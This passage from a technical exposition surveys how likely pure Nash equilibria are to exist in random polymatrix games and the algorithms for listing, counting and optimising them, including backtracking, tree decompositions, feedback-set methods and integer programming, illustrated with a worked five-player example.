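For 1,000 players, these thresholds are about 3.5 and 14 links. Daskalakis and colleagues did not settle what happens between these thresholds. They also proved the Poisson limit for any graph in which every small group of players has enough different neighbours.

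Pure equilibria disappear because some pair of neighbours plays matching pennies whatever the other players do. The probability of this is 1/8 for two players who are linked only to each other. It falls to 1/128 if each has one other neighbour, and to 1/32,768 if each has two others. A random graph on n players with an average of g links per player has about (ng/2)e^(−2g) isolated pairs, which become rare only once g exceeds roughly 0.5 log n. On graphs where each player has a bounded number of neighbours, such as grids, the probability that an equilibrium exists is exponentially small in n.

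Sums of pairwise payoffs usually cannot produce these tables. A polymatrix game can reproduce 14 of the 16 best-response tables for a player with two neighbours, 104 of the 256 for three neighbours, and only 1,882 of the 65,536 for four. The results for dense graphs therefore do not automatically apply to random polymatrix games. The result that games on sparse random graphs lack equilibria does carry over, because an isolated pair with independent random weights also has a fixed chance of playing matching pennies.

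When every player is linked to every other, random weights give the same average number of equilibria as random tables but a different distribution. Suppose all weights and biases are independent standard normal variables. If two profiles differ in d players, a player's sums at the two profiles have a correlation of about 1 − 2d/n, because they use the same weights. Adding up the probability that both profiles are equilibria, over all ordered pairs of different profiles, gives an average number of equilibrium pairs that tends to e^(−2/π)/(1 − 2/π), or about 1.46. This average would be 1 for a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the number of equilibria varies more from game to game with pairwise payoffs.

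## How can all pure equilibria be listed?

A game can have exponentially many pure equilibria, so any algorithm may need exponential time just to list them. Computer scientists therefore measure a listing algorithm's running time against the size of its output as well as its input. An algorithm is output-polynomial if its total running time is at most polynomial in the size of the game and the number of equilibria. It has polynomial delay if the time before the first output, between consecutive outputs, and after the last output is at most polynomial in the size of the game alone. Polynomial delay is the stronger property because it also limits the time needed to produce only part of the list, such as the first thousand equilibria.

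Unless P = NP, no output-polynomial algorithm can list the pure equilibria of every polymatrix game. On a game with no pure equilibrium, such an algorithm would stop within some polynomial time bound. Running it for that long would therefore decide whether a game has a pure equilibrium, which is an NP-complete problem. If the algorithm was still running, an equilibrium would have to exist, and otherwise its output would give the answer.

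The following two-action game serves as an example. The second column gives each player's sum h_i + Σ W_ij x_j.

| Player | Sum | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x_2 | copy player 2 |
| 2 | x_1 | copy player 1 |
| 3 | 1 + x_2 + x_4 | + unless players 2 and 4 both play − |
| 4 | 1 − x_3 + x_5 | + unless player 3 plays + and player 5 plays − |
| 5 | x_4 | copy player 4 |

No sum can be zero, so the game is tie-free.

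### Checking every profile

The simplest method is to check every profile and keep those from which no player gains by switching. Gambit, a software package for game theory, has a solver that does this for games with explicit payoffs. Since version 17.0.0, the solver can report each equilibrium as soon as it finds it.

In a two-action polymatrix game, one can go through the profiles in binary counting order and update the players' sums at each step. On average, fewer than two players change their action per step, so a 30-player game takes about 60 billion additions.

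The delay can be exponential too. If 40 players are all linked and want to match each other, the only equilibria are everyone on − and everyone on +. Counting from the first to the second passes through about a trillion other profiles.

### Fixing actions one at a time

Backtracking fixes the players' actions one by one and abandons a partial choice as soon as some player can no longer be playing a best response. When each player has two actions, the players whose actions are already fixed contribute a known amount to player i's sum, and the others can change it by at most the total of their absolute weights. Player i must play + if the sum is certain to be positive and − if it is certain to be negative, and this forced action may force others.

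In the example, we branch on player 2 and then on player 4:

1. Player 2 plays +. Player 1 must play +, and so must player 3, whose sum is at least 1.
   - If player 4 plays +, so does player 5. This gives the equilibrium (+, +, +, +, +).
   - If player 4 plays −, so does player 5. This gives (+, +, +, −, −).
2. Player 2 plays −. Player 1 must play −, and player 3 now copies player 4.
   - If player 4 plays +, so do players 3 and 5. This gives (−, −, +, +, +).
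   - If player 4 plays −, so do players 3 and 5. Player 4's sum is then 1, so player 4 would switch, and the search abandons this branch.

The search finds all three equilibria in four branches instead of 32 profiles.

With more actions, the search can delete action a of player i if some other action b gives i a higher payoff against every remaining combination of the others' actions. This is easy to check with pairwise payoffs, because the smallest total advantage of b over a is the sum of its smallest advantages on each of i's links. The search can therefore check each neighbour's actions separately instead of going through their joint choices.

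Deletions of this kind sometimes solve the game. Audet, Belhaiza and Hansen (2006), in *Enumeration of All the Extreme Equilibria in Game Theory*, give an example with three players and two actions each. Player 2's first action is always worse than the second. After it is deleted, player 1's first action is also always worse than the second, and after that one is deleted, the same is true for player 3. The one remaining profile is the only equilibrium. The inequality has to be strict, because deleting an action that is never better than another can remove equilibria.

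Backtracking is often fast in practice but has no good worst-case guarantee. In the games built from 3-SAT formulas, for instance, it may reach exponentially many dead ends before it finds an equilibrium or shows that none exists.

Much of the software for this search comes from biology, because the pure equilibria of a tie-free two-action game are the fixed points of a Boolean network. Several recent programs use answer set programming, in which the user describes the solutions with logical rules and a general solver finds them. *mpbn* (Trinh, Benhamou and Paulevé, 2024) compares such tools by how quickly they find a first fixed point and how many networks they finish within a time limit. *Scalable Counting of Minimal Trap Spaces and Fixed Points in Boolean Networks* (2025) deals with counting fixed points in large networks, which can be useful when there are too many to list.

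### Entering only branches that contain an equilibrium

The search can avoid dead ends if it can quickly decide the extension question of whether there is a pure equilibrium in which certain players choose certain actions. It then enters only branches that contain at least one equilibrium. Between two outputs, it goes back up through at most n players and down again through at most n, so with m actions per player it decides at most 2nm extension questions. If each takes polynomial time, the delay between outputs is polynomial.

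This works for two-action games on trees. In the tables of Irfan and Ortiz's tree algorithm, one can remove the actions that conflict with the fixed ones.

Simon and Wojtczak studied the extension question for coordination games, where players choose colours and links reward matching. In the table, |G| is the number of links plus nm, where m is the number of colours.

| Coordination game | Time to decide the extension question |
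|---|---|
| One-way ring | order of \|G\| |
| No directed cycles, equal weights, each player influences at most one other | order of \|G\|^2.5 |
| Everyone linked, equal weights, no bonuses | order of nm · m! |
| Two colours, all fixed players on the same colour | order of \|G\| |
| Two colours, fixed players on different colours | NP-complete |
| Three colours, one fixed player | NP-complete |

Both NP-completeness results hold even without directed cycles or bonuses and with equal weights.

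On a ring, the algorithm starts from a player whose colour is fixed and works out which colours each following player could have. If no player's colour is fixed, one can pick any player and try each of its colours in turn.

In the second row of the table, the players form trees in which all influence runs towards a root. Simon and Wojtczak compare this to indirect elections, in which voters choose delegates. To test whether player i can choose colour c, the algorithm assigns c to every player who influences i and can choose c. The rest must spread over other colours so that no colour becomes better for i than c. Checking whether this is possible is a matching problem, which has fast algorithms. With unequal weights, this step can encode the partition problem, and the extension question becomes NP-hard.

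Suppose every player is linked to every other, and in a pure equilibrium some player chooses colour a although b is also available. Then a must have more players than b, since otherwise the player would get a higher payoff by switching to b. So if the colours are ranked by their number of players, everyone chooses their highest-ranked available colour. Testing all m! rankings of the m colours therefore finds every pure equilibrium. With three colours, there are at most six, however many players there are. Simon and Wojtczak state this result for a wider class of graphs, which includes two separate linked pairs. For two such pairs, the method misses equilibria in which the pairs choose different colours, because no single ranking produces them.

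The two-colour result for a single prescribed colour does not give polynomial delay, because the search soon has to fix different colours for different players. With two colours, one can still find in linear time the choices that all equilibria share, because a player who chooses the same colour in the lowest and highest equilibria chooses it in every equilibrium. With three colours, deciding whether a given player chooses a given colour in every equilibrium is coNP-complete, even without directed cycles.

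Listing can still be fast when the extension question is hard. In the games from the previous section where each player prefers + exactly when no neighbour plays it, the equilibria are the maximal independent sets of the graph. Deciding whether some equilibrium has a given set of players all playing − is NP-complete. The reduction from 3-SAT uses two linked players for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and one player for each clause, linked to its three literals. In any equilibrium where all clause players play −, exactly one player in each variable's pair plays +, and every clause player has a neighbour playing +. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

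All the maximal independent sets can nevertheless be listed with polynomial delay:

1. Find one set by adding players greedily.
2. For each set S found and each player v outside it, add v, remove v's neighbours, and then add further players greedily until the set is maximal again.
3. Stop when this produces no new sets.

The procedure reaches every maximal independent set T. If the current set S is not T, some player v is in T but not in S. Because T is independent, v has no neighbours among the players in both S and T, so they all stay when v is added. Each such step therefore increases the overlap with T, until the set is T. Each set leads to at most n others, which keeps the delay polynomial, but the procedure must store every set it has found.

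### A compact description of all equilibria

On graphs of small treewidth, a game may have exponentially many equilibria and still allow a short description of all of them. Daskalakis obtains one from the Markov random field described in the section on treewidth, with ε set to 0. The product of the players' factors is then 1 at the pure equilibria and 0 elsewhere. A standard algorithm passes messages along a tree decomposition and sums these products over all profiles that contain a given joint choice of actions in a bag. This gives the number of equilibria that contain each such choice.

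The example game is on a line, and the bags {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} are large enough to test every player's best response. These are the joint choices with nonzero entries:

| Bag | Joint choice | Number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | (+, +) | 2 |
| {1, 2} | (−, −) | 1 |
| {2, 3, 4} | (+, +, +) | 1 |
| {2, 3, 4} | (+, +, −) | 1 |
| {2, 3, 4} | (−, +, +) | 1 |
| {3, 4, 5} | (+, +, +) | 2 |
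| {3, 4, 5} | (+, −, −) | 1 |

To list the equilibria, one picks an entry in the first bag and then a matching entry in each following bag. A matching entry always exists, so one never has to backtrack. For example, the only match for (−, −) in the second bag is (−, +, +). This matches (+, +, +) in the third bag, which gives the equilibrium (−, −, +, +, +).

The tables save nothing when there are only three equilibria. But if 100 players form 50 separate coordination pairs, there are 2^50 equilibria, about a quadrillion, and 50 tables with two entries each describe them all. The entries also give the exact number of equilibria, so counting is easy when the tables are small, although it is #P-complete in general.

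The cost is that of the standard tree-decomposition algorithm.

### Trying all actions of a few players

For tie-free two-action games, a set P of players that meets every positive cycle gives another method. Once the actions of the players in P are fixed, the others have at most one equilibrium among themselves, and repeated simultaneous best responses find it if it exists. Aracena and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. For each of the 2^|P| ways to fix the actions of P:

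1. Start with all other players on −.
2. Let them all switch to their best responses at the same time, for n rounds.
3. Keep the resulting profile if nobody, in P or outside it, would now gain by switching.

This takes about 2^|P| n² best-response calculations. In a polymatrix game, each calculation is a sum over the player's incoming links.

The example has two positive cycles, one between players 1 and 2 and one between players 4 and 5. We can therefore take P = {2, 5}. The negative cycle between players 3 and 4 remains.

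| Players 2 and 5 | Start (1, 3, 4) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | −, −, − | +, +, + | +, +, + | +, +, + | (+, +, +, +, +) |
| +, − | −, −, − | +, +, + | +, +, − | +, +, − | (+, +, +, −, −) |
| −, + | −, −, − | −, −, + | −, +, + | −, +, + | (−, −, +, +, +) |
| −, − | −, −, − | −, −, + | −, +, + | −, +, − | no equilibrium |

In the last row, players 3 and 4 play matching pennies. They return to their starting actions in round 4 and never settle.

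Choosing P = {2, 4} instead shows why the final check must include the players in P. If players 2 and 4 both play −, the others immediately settle on −, but player 4 would then switch to +.

A faster version updates the players one at a time. It uses a set F that contains P and meets every cycle, whatever its sign. Each pass first updates the players outside F, each after the players outside F who influence them, and then updates the players in F but not in P. With this order, |F| − |P| + 1 passes are enough, instead of n rounds.

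Finding the smallest P is NP-hard, so Aracena and colleagues build P greedily. They go through the players, starting with those who have the fewest links, and add a player to P if that player would close a positive circuit with players already left out. A circuit may visit a player more than once, so two negative cycles that share a player can form a positive circuit, and P may be larger than necessary.

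The size of P affects the running time much more than the size of the network does. On a model of macrophage activation with 321 components, P had three members and the algorithm took about half a second. It did not finish on two other biological networks, with 139 and 247 components, where P had 39 and 42 members. Even 39 members give about 550 billion combinations of actions. An earlier algorithm by Veliz-Cuba, which does not rely on P, took about 23 seconds on average on the first of these two networks and 70 minutes on the second.

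The method also works for games with ties if P includes every player who can be indifferent. Each remaining player then always has a unique best response.

### A 0–1 programme for extreme equilibria

Audet and colleagues list all the extreme equilibria, which are the corners of the polytopes that make up the set of mixed equilibria. The extreme equilibria include all the pure equilibria.

Let X_i(a) be the probability that player i plays a, and let α_i be i's payoff. For each action there is also a variable U_i(a), which must be 0 or 1. The equilibria are the solutions of these conditions, for every player i and action a:

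- Σ X_i(a) = 1, summed over i's actions, and X_i(a) ≥ 0
- X_i(a) + U_i(a) ≤ 1
- 0 ≤ α_i − Σ A_ij(a, b) X_j(b) ≤ L_i U_i(a), summed over all other players j and their actions b

Here L_i is the sum, over all other players j, of the difference between the largest and smallest entries of A_ij. If U_i(a) is 0, the last condition requires a to be a best response. If U_i(a) is 1, the second condition sets the probability of a to zero. The conditions are linear because expected payoffs are sums over links, so standard integer programming software can solve them.

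The algorithm finds one extreme equilibrium, looks for others with the same values of the U_i(a), then excludes that combination of values and continues. In an example with three players who have three actions each, it finds seven extreme equilibria, three of them pure, in a search with 107 nodes.

Audet and colleagues tested it on random three-player games with up to 13 actions per player. At the largest size, ten games with full payoff matrices had 138 extreme equilibria on average and took about an hour each. When only 12% of the matrix entries were nonzero, the games had about 2,500 extreme equilibria and took five hours on average. These times are long partly because the workstation was old and partly because mixed equilibria are much harder to list than pure ones. One can find all the pure equilibria of such a game by checking 13^3 = 2,197 profiles.

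More specialised software exists for two-player games. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses lrsNash to list the extreme equilibria in exact arithmetic, then reconstructs the whole equilibrium set from that list, including any continuous families.

The programme can also be useful for finding pure equilibria when there are many players. Requiring every X_i(a) to be 0 or 1 and replacing U_i(a) with 1 − X_i(a) leaves only the pure equilibria. Each time the solver finds one, it adds the condition that at least one player's action must differ from that equilibrium, until no solution remains. In a tie-free game, it can require at least two players' actions to differ, because no two equilibria differ in only one.

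### Choosing the best equilibrium without listing them

Often one wants only the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Finding it is hard even in simple coordination games, where it is easy to find both an equilibrium and the profile with the highest total payoff.

Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games*, first consider the profile with the highest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium. This profile can be found in polynomial time as a minimum cut if, on every link, the two players' combined payoff from the two matching outcomes is at least as high as from the two non-matching ones. The condition holds whenever both matching outcomes are equilibria of the game on each link. In games where players want to differ, finding the best profile is NP-hard.

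The profile with the highest total payoff may not be an equilibrium, because players ignore how their choices affect their neighbours' payoffs. Suppose type-A players get 0.9 for each neighbour they match on action 1 and 0.1 for each they match on action 2, while type-B players get the reverse. A type-B player has three type-A neighbours on action 1 and one type-B neighbour on action 2. Action 1 gives this player 0.3 and action 2 gives 0.9, so the player chooses action 2. However, the total payoff from these links, including what the neighbours get, is 3 under action 1 and only 1.8 under action 2.

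In general, let γ_A and γ_B be the two types' payoffs for matching on action 1, with γ_A ≥ γ_B, and let 1 − γ_A and 1 − γ_B be their payoffs for matching on action 2. Deligkas and colleagues determine exactly when the best equilibrium is easy to find:

- If γ_A ≤ 1/2 or γ_B ≥ 1/2, some action is at least as good as the other for both types, and everyone choosing it is optimal.
- If γ_A = 1 and γ_B = 0, a minimum cut gives the best equilibrium.
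- In all other cases, finding it is NP-hard.

The proof of hardness starts from the problem of finding the smallest set of elements that includes at least one member of each given triple. Each element and each triple has a player. A triple player will choose action 1 only if at least one of its three element players does too. In the best equilibrium, all triple players choose action 1. Every element player choosing action 1 lowers the total payoff, so the best equilibrium has as few of them as possible.

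Integer programming can still find the best equilibrium in many practical cases. *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm* (Dragotto and Scatamacchia, 2021) starts with the profile that has the highest total payoff and checks whether any player can gain by switching. If player i would gain by switching to action a, the algorithm adds the condition that i's payoff must be at least what a would give against the others' actions. This condition excludes the current profile but no equilibrium. The solver then finds the best remaining profile and repeats the check. The first profile from which nobody gains by switching is the best equilibrium. In a small two-player example, the first profile has a total payoff of 8, but player 2 can gain by switching, and adding one condition leads to an equilibrium with a total of 5.

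If the search excludes each equilibrium it finds and then continues, it lists all pure equilibria from highest to lowest total payoff. If the list is too long to finish, the equilibria found so far are the ones with the highest total payoff.

On graphs with small treewidth and few neighbours per player, the tables of the tree decomposition also make it easy to find a pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The total payoff is a sum over links, and the two players on each link appear together in some bag, so each table entry can store the highest total payoff of any equilibrium that contains it instead of the number of such equilibria.
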